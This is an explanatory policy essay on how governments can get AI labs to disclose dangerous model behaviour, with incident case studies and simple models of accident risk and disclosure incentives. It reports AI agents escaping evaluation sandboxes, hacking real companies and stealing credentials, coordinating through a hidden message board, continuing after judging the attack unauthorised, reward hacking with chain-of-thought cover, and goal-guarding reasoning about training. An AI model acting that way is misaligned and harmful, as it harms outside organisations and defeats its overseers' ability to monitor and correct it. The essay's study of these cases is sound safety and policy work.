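# How governments can get AI labs to share what they know about dangerous model behaviour

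## What labs know and how dangerous systems arise by accident

AI incident disclosure means telling governments, other companies or the public that an AI model has behaved dangerously. It mainly concerns the few companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. These companies are commonly called labs, and laws call them "frontier developers". A lab is usually the first to learn that one of its models deceives people, escapes its limits or has gained a dangerous ability, and for a time it may be the only one to know. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains that California, New York and Illinois require labs to report some of the most serious events. The European Union's AI Act contains a similar duty. Such rules let authorities respond to an event, and may also keep the same lab or a competitor from accidentally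 building or running a dangerous system. US federal agencies have used the term "super intelligence" for AI in their documents since September 2026.

### What a lab sees at each stage

A model is a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of numerical settings, called weights. Engineers use a training procedure to find the weights rather than choosing them by hand. In pretraining, the procedure adjusts the weights until the model predicts text well. Later stages turn the model into an assistant, and much of this work now uses reinforcement learning (RL). In RL, the model attempts a task, a grader (a program or another model) scores the attempt, and the procedure adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The task, its tools and its grader are together called an "environment". Many current models also write out their reasoning, or "chain of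 thought", as text before they act. Usually only the lab can read this text in full.

A lab can learn things from its training records that a customer cannot find out. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how, during training in February 2026, a model called Claude Mythos Preview began writing notes to "the reviewer", even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. The model also added too many disclaimers, because a reward meant to encourage honesty favoured them. Anthropic discarded three days of training and resumed from an earlier copy. In April it froze its production environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of them for faults, including tasks on which a model could cheat and tasks that did not work. It also discovered that some runs had accidentally trained on the chain of thought, which may teach a model to hide its reasoning.

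Before releasing a model, labs run evaluations, which test what it can do and how it behaves. They test dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computers, in a sandbox, which is an isolated computing environment meant to keep the model away from real systems. Labs often switch off the filters that public users face to measure the model's full ability, so the version under test is often the riskiest one.

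Evaluations produce more transcripts than any staff could read. Anthropic searched about 141,000 of them for cases in which a model had reached the internet during a hacking test, and in July 2026 it disclosed three incidents. In August it found a fourth, from January, in a batch the search had missed. It then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe. A lab can therefore hold evidence of an incident for seven months without knowing it, and a duty to report what it knows would not have led it to disclose that incident any sooner.

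Staff also use new models for their own work, mainly programming and research, sometimes long before the public gets them. Some models are never released. Arnold and Llerena point out that these internal models will most often be more capable than the public ones and may run with fewer safeguards. They think the gap may grow as labs use AI to speed up their own research.

When a lab releases a model, it adds protections and usually publishes a system card, which describes the tests and the known faults. Outsiders can then examine the model, but only the protected version. The system card also can't include faults the lab has missed. For example, Anthropic's audits before release gave no warning of behaviour as bad as that in its four incidents.

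### Incidents, near misses and accidents

Writers on the subject do not agree on terms. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, count as an incident any event that caused harm or could have done so. For rules about labs, it is more useful to separate events that caused harm from those that only could have. Here, an incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or broke through a limit set for it, and a near miss is an event that could have become an incident but did not. A model that gets out of its sandbox has caused an incident even if it touches nothing outside, because it broke a limit, while a failed attempt is a near miss. A control incident is an incident in which the AI system breaks its operator's limits without being instructed to and without an outside attacker directing it (US federal agencies have their own definition).

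Accidental development means producing a model with dangerous abilities or tendencies that its makers did not intend or did not notice. Claude Sonnet 3.7 is a mild example. It tended to cheat on tasks, and Anthropic detected this only late in training.

Accidental deployment means letting a model act in a setting its makers never meant it to reach. Anthropic's four incidents are examples. An outside partner had built the tests, and a configuration mistake connected the models to the open internet with their hacking safeguards off. The models had been told that they had no internet access. One model, Claude Mythos 5, published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed. Another, Claude Opus 4.7, attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target and deleted records there.

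The two kinds of accident can occur together. Anthropic at first attributed its incidents mostly to operational failure. After a longer study, it concluded that the models had also explained away considerable evidence that they were on the real internet, and that this was a fault in the models. A lab's first account of an incident can therefore be sincere but wrong about the cause.

Someone about to cause an accident with AI may lack only knowledge that another lab already has, so a warning could prevent it. Warning someone who uses AI to cause harm deliberately, as in a $25.6 million financial scam that Wei and Heim cite, would achieve nothing.

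That knowledge can be an information hazard, meaning true information whose spread can cause harm. Working instructions for escaping a widely used sandbox would be a clear example, much more so than the mere fact that a model had escaped.

### How training can produce a tendency nobody wanted

Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour the grader rewards, and graders are imperfect. If a programming task counts as solved when a set of automated tests passes, a model can earn the reward by writing a working program or by tampering with the tests. Researchers call the tampering reward hacking, and it is common. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes agents that reason explicitly about fooling the grader and sometimes ignore instructions not to.

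When a model rigs a test, it is mostly a nuisance to the lab. The larger worry is that the habit spreads to other behaviour. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025). They taught a model about certain cheats, either by describing them in its instructions or by training it on invented documents about them. Then they trained it by RL on programming tasks where the cheats worked. The model learned to cheat, and afterwards it also misbehaved in unrelated tests. This is called "emergent misalignment" because nobody had trained the model to misbehave in those tests.

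Three researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies advanced models, tried the same design on openly available models, which helps show whether the result depended on something peculiar to Anthropic's models or methods. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom found that most of their models learned to cheat, but the wider misbehaviour was inconsistent. In one run, a small model misbehaved in 65% of trials of one test, called "Frame Colleague", but in only 2.5% to 5.5% of trials of three others. When the researchers added a common penalty that keeps a model close to its starting point, some models kept cheating while their chain of thought described an honest attempt at the problem, so a lab that relied on reading the reasoning would have missed the cheating.

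Anthropic published a larger experiment in August 2026. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2026) trained a model the size of Claude Opus, one of the company's large models, on 80 of the company's real environments. Models had already cheated in some of these environments during real training runs, and reviewers had found that the others were open to cheating. The researchers think the result is a plausible picture of what an ordinary training run might produce at a lab that did not look for such faults.

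Before this training, the model never carried out an unauthorised attack in the simulated hacking tests. Afterwards it broke out of its simulated sandbox, stole credentials and attacked other companies' systems to get an answer key. It also tampered with its own reward, and gave advice on building biological weapons because a grader seemed to want it. But where there was no obvious grader to satisfy, it appeared well behaved, and the researchers found no sign of self-preservation or sabotage. They say ordinary behavioural tests would have revealed little of the problem.

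The evidence has limits. Another language model simulated the systems under attack, so nobody knows how far the behaviour would carry over to real ones. The researchers also deliberately picked faulty training environments, which would be much rarer in a normal mix. Anthropic ran the same simulations on several of its public models, and none misbehaved to the same degree. Even so, the before-and-after comparison makes a good case that cheating in training can unintentionally produce a model willing to attack real systems.

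The remedies are partial. Labs can find and repair faulty environments, and Anthropic's freeze in April was for this purpose, but the company admits that human reviewers wrongly dismissed some warnings from its automated monitors. It has also found that adding environments designed to teach good conduct can substantially reduce reward hacking. For the cheating that these measures miss, Qi and colleagues recommend inoculation prompting, in which trainers tell the model that the shortcut is acceptable in this exercise so that taking it does not teach the model to break rules more generally.

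### The Hugging Face breach of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI broke into part of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for public use. An agent is a model that uses software tools to carry out a task by itself. Nobody had asked these agents to attack Hugging Face.

OpenAI was using an evaluation called ExploitGym to measure whether two models could find and exploit flaws in software. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The company had switched off the usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. It ran tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone and without internet access, although all of them could reach a shared internal service for installing software packages. OpenAI's models had never produced a correct answer to 198 of the 898 tasks, and some tasks were impossible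 because of mistakes in the test.

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the trouble had begun two months earlier, in May, when agents in training runs started using the package service as a message board to leave one another notes. By late May some had used the service to reach the internet, and an internal team noticed. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm; the staff on call traced it to an ExploitGym run and advised that there was no need to stop it. Agents then overloaded the service, which failed on 4 July. The security team took it offline, blocked the known routes and rebuilt it, which cleared the message board as a side effect. Testing resumed on 7 July. The leaders of that response did not understand that agents had been co-operating, and information that one part of the lab had held for weeks had not reached the people who could have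 acted on it.

By 8 July agents had rebuilt the message board and found a new way to the internet. The research group METR later investigated with help from a researcher at another non-profit, Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Between 11 and 13 July they ran their own code on 41 of the company's production servers, took credentials and some internal data, and copied four private code repositories.

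They did this to pass the test. Many agents already had the answers they were supposed to find, but believed the grader would also check how they had got them, and hoped to learn from Hugging Face how the grader worked. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the attack could not have raised any scores. Some agents noticed they were attacking a real company, wrote that this was probably unauthorised, and carried on. Others refused to take part.

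The research model's dangerous behaviour also developed by accident. After the breach, OpenAI reviewed its training records and found that probing computer systems for ways to cheat and passing information to other agents without permission had both become more frequent during a training run that contributed to the model. Training had rewarded some of the cheating. OpenAI already had these records before the breach but did this analysis only afterwards. It also wasn't running its chain-of-thought monitors on the evaluation. OpenAI estimates that they would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

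The public learned of the breach from its victim, Hugging Face. The company announced on 16 July, in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), that an autonomous AI agent system had broken into part of its infrastructure and reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. It had found no tampering with the models and datasets that its users rely on, and it had informed law enforcement. It did not know which model was behind the attack, but suggested either a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or an open one without restrictions. Neither suggestion was right, because the attack came from a lab's own test that had escaped containment.

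OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but as a worried customer checking whether its own data was safe. Two days later an alarm went off inside OpenAI, by which time agents were attacking the lab's own research systems. At first nothing connected the alarm with Hugging Face. On 20 July, a week after the intrusion had ended, the two companies compared stolen credentials and found that they matched, according to OpenAI's technical report.

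On 21 July OpenAI (2026) said publicly that its models were responsible for the breach. It identified them as GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, and said that both had been running with reduced safeguards during a test and had been looking for the test's solutions. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the research organisation GovAI, reports that Californian officials later said the breach fell below the level at which state law requires a report. A week after its first statement, OpenAI added that the unreleased model was a research prototype and that agents had also used four accounts on four other services.

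Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, noted on 29 July that OpenAI had still not said when it realised its models were to blame, or whether other models had taken part. Arnold and Llerena asked how secure the sandbox had been and whether earlier events should have warned the company. The last question was especially relevant to other labs because it affects what to look for in their own records. OpenAI described earlier incidents from training in a presentation at the Black Hat security conference, given on 5 August according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The full reports by OpenAI and METR followed on 26 August, five weeks after the first statement.

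Those reports also leave gaps. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and looked almost entirely at the week from 7 to 13 July. Their remit excluded the earlier events in training, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems and the company's response. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their text, but they state that the report discloses any cut that was important to their conclusions. They had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. They did not check OpenAI's own report, so the account of how the model acquired its tendencies in training rests on OpenAI's word. OpenAI was still reviewing why the warnings of May and June had not led to an earlier response.

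## How one lab's warning prevents accidents at other labs

OpenAI's warnings of May and June 2026 did not get from one team to another within the company. Warning a different company takes more steps. First, a lab has to notice that something went wrong, understand why, and tell someone. Then another lab has to receive the warning, believe it, and change how it trains or tests its models. If any step fails, the second lab runs the same risk as it would have without the warning.

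Small weaknesses at each step can stop most warnings. If each of the six steps worked 80% of the time, independently of the others, only about 26% of warnings would get through. The 80% is invented, but the calculation shows why a law that only requires labs to share what they know may achieve little when the other steps are weak.

### What breaks each step

Labs miss some problems even when they check for them. Anthropic tested the monitor it uses on training runs against a set of realistic reward hacks. The monitor caught about 90% of them often enough to flag a severe problem, but it was unreliable on some subtler kinds, such as doing only the part of a task that the grader would check. When Anthropic let a model rewrite caught examples up to 50 times to get them past the monitor, about 40% of them dropped below the threshold for a severe problem. Anthropic considers that test unrealistically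 hard because it does not train its models against the monitor.

Additional observers can fill some of these gaps. Wei and Heim cite a study estimating that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft were reported to the US aviation regulator. Most reports came through one central system, but air traffic staff supplied 7% of all reports and added details to another 7%.

Understanding what went wrong is often harder than noticing it. Before Anthropic's staff began using Claude Mythos Preview, the model's training records had shown some loosely similar cheating. Nobody could tell how this would carry over to real work, and Anthropic later admitted that it had not known how risky the model was when it first let staff use it. Another lab that acted only on Anthropic's first account of its July incidents would have checked its own network connections and left its training unchanged,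 but Anthropic's later assessment also found fault with the models.

Labs then have to tell others, but mostly they don't. Sean McGregor started work in 2018 on the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms caused by AI, and hoped that companies and governments would also collect and share such records. He writes in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (McGregor, 2026) that they have not done so as he hoped, and that companies keep repeating one another's mistakes.

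A published warning may also fail to reach anyone who can use it. Wei and Heim find that independent databases lack support from the companies concerned and often leave out the details an engineer would need in order to learn from an event. For example, an entry saying that a chatbot gave dangerous advice is of little use to someone deciding which training tasks to remove.

The receiving lab must also believe that the problem is real and that its own models could have it. It usually cannot inspect the other lab's records, and it knows that a competitor may have reasons to play a problem down. Finally, it has to spend time and money on a fix. Anthropic needed several months to develop its remedy for models that resorted to blackmail in tests. A lab worried about falling behind may put off such work.

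### Five labs try the same method

A simple example shows how much a warning can achieve when all the steps work. Suppose five labs try the same new training method one after another, and each has a 30% chance of an accident. Without warnings, the expected number of accidents is 5 × 0.3 = 1.5. The chance that all five labs avoid an accident is 0.7⁵, or about 17%, so the chance of at least one accident is about 83%.

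Now suppose that the first lab to have an accident warns the rest, and that the warning removes 80% of the risk for every later lab. Their risk falls from 30% to 6%. The expected number of accidents then has two parts. One is the first accident, which happens with probability 0.83. The other consists of accidents at the labs that come after it. If lab 1 has the first accident (probability 0.3), four labs follow with a risk of 6% each. If lab 2 has it (0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21), three labs follow, and so on:

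0.06 × (0.3 × 4 + 0.21 × 3 + 0.147 × 2 + 0.103 × 1) ≈ 0.13

The total is about 0.97, so the warning prevents more than a third of the accidents. But the chance of at least one accident is still 83%, because no lab receives a warning until the first accident has happened. This is a good result for accidents like a stolen database, but the warning comes too late if the first accident could be a catastrophe.

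Only a warning that comes before the first accident can lower the 83%, and in this example that means a warning from a near miss. Suppose that 30% of attempts still end in an accident, another 30% end in a near miss, and the remaining 40% pass without any event. A lab that has a near miss recognises it and warns the others, and this warning is as useful as one from an accident. Let A(n) be the chance that n labs, none of them warned, all avoid an accident:

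A(n) = 0.4 × A(n − 1) + 0.3 × 0.94ⁿ⁻¹, with A(0) = 1

The first term covers the case where the first lab has nothing to report, so the others continue unwarned. The second covers the case where it has a near miss and warns the others, each of which then has a 94% chance of avoiding an accident. The chance that no lab has an accident is 70% with one lab, 56% with two, 49% with three, 45% with four and 41% with five. With five labs, the chance of at least one accident is therefore 59%.

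| Who sends warnings | Expected accidents | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1.50 | 83% |
| Labs that have an accident | 0.97 | 83% |
| Labs that have an accident or a near miss | 0.70 | 59% |

Even if every attempt that avoided an accident produced a near-miss warning, the chance of at least one accident would fall only to 45%, because nobody can warn the first lab and the other four would each still have a 6% risk. To lower it further, labs would have to find the danger before anyone tries the method at full scale, for instance in small trials, and share what they found.

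The example makes several assumptions that favour warnings. One is that the labs try the method one after another. If all five tried it at the same time, warnings would come too late and the expected number of accidents would return to 1.5, so a slow warning is much less useful in an industry where competitors work on similar ideas at once. The example also assumes that every lab heeds warnings. If the last of the five ignored them, the expected number of accidents in the second row would rise from 0.97 to 1.15, removing about a third of the benefit. If warnings got through only 26% of the time, as in the earlier calculation, the expected number would be about 1.36, assuming that labs learn only from the first accident.

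### When AI labs published their failures

The best evidence that such warnings work between AI labs comes from July 2026. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had carried out the Hugging Face breach. Two days later, Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests and began searching their records. It had found its three intrusions by the next day. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) states that the company began the search in response to OpenAI's disclosure. This is Anthropic's own account, but the timing is consistent with it, and a company has little to gain from crediting a competitor with prompting it to find its own mistakes.

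Without this, the incidents would probably not have come to light soon. The earliest dated from April, and neither of the two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach, out of three, had noticed anything. In this case every step worked, and the whole process took no more than three days.

OpenAI's statement was short, and Anthropic's fault was different. OpenAI's agents had exploited a previously unknown software flaw to escape a closed environment, while Anthropic's models used an internet connection that people had left open by mistake. Anthropic only needed to know that models under test had reached real systems, and a technical description of OpenAI's flaw would not have helped it find its own fault. This suggests that a warning can be useful without the details that would make it an information hazard, at least when it is meant to get other labs to search their records.

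Some OpenAI staff knew by late May that agents in training had reached the internet. If the company had told other labs then, Anthropic could have searched its records about two months sooner. This would not have prevented the April intrusion, but the victim might have learned of it earlier.

It is harder to establish whether the disclosure also prevented new accidents. Anthropic promised to monitor its tests more closely and check outside partners more strictly, and it urged other labs to carry out similar reviews. Its newer models also behave better in one relevant test. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic put its models through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, most of which a model could solve only by escaping. Claude Mythos 5 used files or credentials from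 outside the sandbox in 39% of the scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. These figures don't show that the July incidents caused the improvement. Mythos 5.2 also said more often than earlier models that it suspected it was being tested, so the improvement may be partly due to the model learning to recognise tests.

Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that, after the summer's incidents, OpenAI asked the state to require labs to monitor models during training and evaluation for attempts to get past other organisations' security. Under such a law, labs that might ignore or doubt a competitor's blog post about the incidents would still have to monitor for this behaviour.

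#### Reasoning text in the reward

In a second case, two labs made the same mistake, with no sign that one learned from the other. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that a technical error had given the code that calculates rewards access to the model's chain of thought in about 8% of the training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The error had also affected the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic did not know how much the error had changed the way Mythos Preview reasons.

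Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* points out that Anthropic had already found a separate, much smaller leak of this kind in the training of Opus 4.6. Finding it did not lead the company to the larger one. Redwood Research guesses that noticing the larger error in the earlier models would have taken a few hours of work, and setting up a fairly reliable check a couple of weeks. These outsiders admit they are speculating, but their guess suggests that the last step, changing one's own practice, can fail even when the warning comes from inside the lab.

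The same post praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its models' reasoning out of the reward. It later emerged that OpenAI had made the same mistake. It had built a tool to detect such errors automatically, scanned past training runs with it, and found that some graders had been able to read the reasoning of several recent models. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* mentions Anthropic's error only as background, and there is no public evidence that Anthropic's disclosure led OpenAI to look. Still, the case supports one assumption of the five-lab example, that different labs can make the same mistake. If OpenAI shared its detection tool, other labs could check for the error without building their own.

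The review also shows what makes a warning believable. OpenAI showed Redwood Research a draft and added answers to Redwood's most important questions. The reviewer concluded that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the mistake would otherwise have caused. But OpenAI withheld the scale of its training as a commercial secret, and the reviewer considered this the most important missing fact. The reviewer also thought the post would not convince a reader who suspected OpenAI of picking favourable evidence.

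#### A warning from outside the labs

In October 2026 the warning came from Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, occasionally reasoned about how its actions might shape future models through training. For instance, it sometimes considered that a bad action, if rewarded, would make similar actions more likely later. The researchers noticed this while reading transcripts. They had not prompted it, and the tasks did not mention training.

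The model seemed to be protecting goals that it thought its developers wanted. But a model with bad goals might use the same reasoning to behave well during training, so that it could keep those goals and pursue them after release. Højmark and Newman published the finding partly so that labs would look for this behaviour, and they urged labs to disclose it if they saw it in their own training runs. The behaviour matters most during training, but outsiders could study only the finished model, so only the labs can find out how common it is.

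Anthropic has since described something similar, a training episode in which Claude Mythos 5.2 reasoned about whether its answer would affect its later honesty (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*). Anthropic built a test for whether its models try to protect their goals from training, but it may have done so independently of Apollo's post, so this is weaker evidence than the July case.

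### Airlines, railways and rockets

These AI cases are few and recent, but other industries have decades of accident records, which researchers have used to test whether companies learn from one another's failures. The most relevant study, *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses* (Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley, 2016), compared the accident records of US airlines from 1990 to 2007 with earlier accidents and near misses at the same airline and at others. Airlines had fewer accidents after learning from their own and competitors' accidents. They also improved after near misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after near misses that gave no clear sign of serious danger.

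People can easily see an event of that last kind as a success, reasoning that the safeguards must have worked because nobody was hurt. OpenAI's staff reacted in a similar way on 27 June, when they traced an alarm to a hacking test and saw no need to stop the test. In the five-lab example, an unrecognised near miss does nothing to reduce the risk of an accident. If labs recognised only half of their near misses, the chance of at least one accident would be 69% instead of 59%.

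*Aspiration Performance and Railroads' Patterns of Learning from Train Wrecks and Crashes* (Baum and Dahlin, 2007) covers the large US freight railways between 1975 and 2001. A railway whose accident rate was close to its own target learned mainly from its own experience. When the rate moved away from the target in either direction, the railway learned more from the experience of others. If labs behave the same way, those that consider their own record normal will pay the least attention to outside warnings. These may include labs whose record seems normal only because they have not looked for incidents.

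Madsen and Desai found in *Failing to Learn?* (2010) that organisations that launch rockets into orbit learned more from failures than from successes, and that the lessons from failures lasted longer. This supports recording what went wrong, although a model's misbehaviour is easier to overlook than a failed launch.

All three studies find statistical patterns in industries whose companies use similar equipment and whose accidents are mostly public. Airlines that fly the same aircraft can apply the same repair. AI labs use different training software and keep it secret, so a lesson may transfer less well between them. But their models learn in broadly similar ways, and the exposed reasoning at two labs shows that they can have the same specific faults as well as the same general ones.

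### How sharing could raise the risk

The best-known argument against telling competitors more comes from a mathematical model in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team chooses how much speed to give up for safety, and the winner's choice determines the chance of disaster. In this model, the danger grows as the teams learn more about one another's capabilities, and even about their own. A team that knows a rival is close behind has a strong reason to cut safety, and may be more careful without that knowledge.

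Emery-Xu, Park and Trager refined this result in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024). They found that information about capabilities can raise or lower the risk. Rivals who discover that they are close together may cut safety to win, while those who discover that they are far apart can be more cautious, because a small delay will not change who wins.

Work from 2026 also gives reasons both for and against sharing news of capabilities. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) had people in a simulated race choose between safe and unsafe development, under three levels of maximum risk. According to its title, falling behind drove them towards the unsafe option. News that a competitor is ahead could do the same to a lab. But *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models labs that have agreed to limit their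 pace and can see one another's internal progress only after a delay. A longer delay lets a lab build a larger lead before its rival responds, which makes breaking the agreement more tempting, so secrecy about capabilities is dangerous in that situation. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that secrecy may also be a product of the race itself.

None of these models covers the sharing of failures. A lab has reason to hurry if it learns that a rival is close behind, but learning that the rival's grader was reading the chain of thought gives it a reason to check its own graders. A failure report may even reduce the pressure to hurry, since the lab that reports it will probably have to stop and make repairs. The objection is therefore strongest against reports that reveal how far ahead a lab is, and much weaker against reports of what went wrong.

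The two kinds of knowledge are hard to separate completely. When OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, it also revealed that it had an unreleased model more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol. It could have left that out and still prompted Anthropic's search. But any report that a model broke out of a sandbox reveals something about what the model can do. And if a lab hides too much about its model, others cannot judge how serious the failure was, as happened when OpenAI withheld the scale of its training. One compromise is to let an outsider see the sensitive figures and publish only a judgement, though other labs then have to trust the outsider.

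If a warning makes a method safer, labs may use the method more, or move faster because they feel protected. In the five-lab example, the warning cuts the risk of each attempt from 30% to 6%, so a warned lab would have to make five times as many attempts to expect as many accidents as before. An increase of that size seems unlikely for one expensive training method, but it is quite possible for a test that a lab runs thousands of times. A warning can also attract a lab that had avoided the method, raising that lab's risk from zero to 6%. This is most likely when a report describes the method's benefits along with its failure.

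## Why labs keep findings to themselves

A lab that warns others about a dangerous finding bears most of the disadvantages of doing so, while other labs and the public get most of the benefit. The lab can therefore have good commercial reasons to stay silent even if its managers care about safety. Fines, legal protection and rewards each affect a different part of the lab's decision, so a government should first work out what labs fear losing and what they hope to gain.

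### What a lab can lose

If a lab reports that its model attacked a real company, the victim's lawyers can use the report as evidence. Anthropic has warned investors that people could sue it over harm its models cause, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. In October 2026 eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, alleging that it had broken consumer protection laws, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. OpenAI might well have been sued even if it had disclosed nothing, but its lawyers would still have reason to prefer that it publish little. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) saw liability as a barrier to disclosure and suggested safe harbours, which are rules that protect those who report from specified legal consequences if they meet specified conditions.

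Reports can also attract regulators. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports that in the same month the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, demanded documents from both labs about their safety incidents and safeguards. The FTC's chairman had opened the inquiry before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, according to NDTV Profit's *US FTC Launches Sweeping Probe Into OpenAI, Anthropic, Other AI Labs*, so the disclosure didn't cause it. But a lab that has investigated and written up its incidents has more to hand over. NDTV Profit adds that the FTC was likely to examine METR too. If outside investigators expect to be examined themselves, some may be less willing to help labs publish their failures.

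Customers may leave a lab whose models have attacked outsiders, and investors may sell their shares. When Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, observers expected it to be worth more than $1 trillion. A disclosure that lowered a $1 trillion valuation by 0.1% would cost shareholders $1 billion. New models drive the company's revenue, as Wang and Soni report in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026), so a finding that delays a release is expensive even if no customer leaves. Anthropic's filing included 93 pages of risks, such as the risk that its models could resist being shut down. But general warnings like these cost a company much less than a dated account of a particular failure, which plaintiffs and rivals can use against it.

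Economists call information proprietary if disclosing it could change a company's future earnings. Dye (1986), in *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures*, used the distinction to explain why managers publish some of what they know and hold back the rest. Labs have a lot of proprietary information. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, examined what a lab risks by describing the models it uses internally. The lab could reveal how it organises its training, or reveal a new model well before release. News that it had moved a large share of its computing power to internal research might push competitors to do the same. Details of its safeguards could also help attackers, or a misaligned model, get around them.

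Charnock and colleagues think labs can avoid most of these problems by publishing summaries and giving the details only to regulators or trusted outsiders. They concede that a regulator may still dislike what it reads. Labs that share findings directly with one another also have to consider antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors.

Disclosure also puts the most careful labs at a disadvantage. Anthropic found its fourth incident only because it kept searching its records. A lab that had never searched could truthfully report no incidents, and a customer who compared the two numbers would think the careful lab was more dangerous.

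### What a lab can gain

Disclosure can improve a lab's reputation. Charnock and colleagues argue that it gives outsiders a record to check a lab's later claims against, and that labs may compete to be seen as "best in class". Anthropic told investors that it believes the market will reward trustworthy AI, but also that the returns on its safety spending are unclear. Companies have legal reasons to sound pessimistic in a prospectus, but if Anthropic had good evidence that safety pays, it would have had strong reason to present it there.

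Labs that let outsiders examine their systems can also get expert help. David Rein, a METR researcher, spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents and found several new weaknesses. UK and US government testers also tested unreleased safety filters from Anthropic and OpenAI, and the labs used the results to strengthen the filters. But the labs chose to have these safeguards tested, and a lab gets less help from reporting a fault it already understands.

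In *Message Incoming*, Croxton, Robusto and colleagues (2024) proposed a voluntary, confidential reporting system run by a US agency that does not enforce rules. They expected companies to use it partly to earn favour with the agencies that do. Little has happened since to support that expectation. The two labs that received the FTC's demands had both disclosed incidents, but they are also two of the largest labs and would probably have been early targets anyway.

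A lab may also report because it expects someone else to expose the problem. OpenAI announced its part in the Hugging Face breach only after the victim had gone public and the stolen credentials had been matched, by which point it had almost no chance of keeping its role secret. The earlier events in training, which only OpenAI knew about, became public months after they happened.

Anthropic's disclosure that month is harder to explain in this way, because neither of the victims it reached had noticed anything. Perhaps it expected more reputational benefit than most labs would, because it had built its business on being the safety-minded one. OpenAI's announcement had probably also made such an admission less damaging, since Anthropic would not be the only lab in the news. And the people who run labs may simply want to prevent accidents. Governments can welcome such motives but would be unwise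 to rely on them at every lab.

### When reporting pays

These gains and losses can be combined in a simple rule. Let b be the lab's own benefit from reporting, and c the cost of reporting. If the lab reports, it ends up with b − c. If it stays silent, there is a chance p that someone finds out, and it then loses F, which covers everything the discovery costs it. Silence therefore costs the lab pF on average. It does better by reporting when b − c is greater than −pF, or:

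b + pF > c

Society gains from a report under a different condition:

b + benefit to others > c

The warning's benefit to others includes preventing accidents at other labs. This benefit appears only in the second condition because nobody pays the lab for it.

Take a lab with a finding that would help its competitors avoid a serious accident. The following figures are illustrative and don't come from any real lab:

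| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Lab's own benefit from reporting (b) | $5m |
| Cost of reporting (c) | $50m |
| Benefit to others | $500m |
| Chance that concealment is found out (p) | 0.3 |
| Lab's loss if it is found out (F) | $1m |

The left side of the lab's condition is 5 + 0.3 × 1 = $5.3m, far below the $50m cost of disclosure, so the lab stays silent. Society would gain 5 + 500 = $505m from the disclosure, about ten times its cost.

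In this example, better detection alone would not change the lab's decision. Even if the lab were certain to be caught, the left side would be only $6m, because the F of $1m represents a modest fine with no other consequences. In reality, discovery could lead to the lawsuits and lost customers that the lab was trying to avoid. If it brought the full $50m of those costs as well as the fine, F would be $51m and the left side would be 5 + 0.3 × 51 = $20.3m. The lab would still stay silent unless it thought the chance of discovery was above about 88%.

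The condition for society probably understates the value of disclosure. It counts the lab's whole $50m loss as a loss to society, but if some customers move to a safer competitor, part of that money goes to the competitor.

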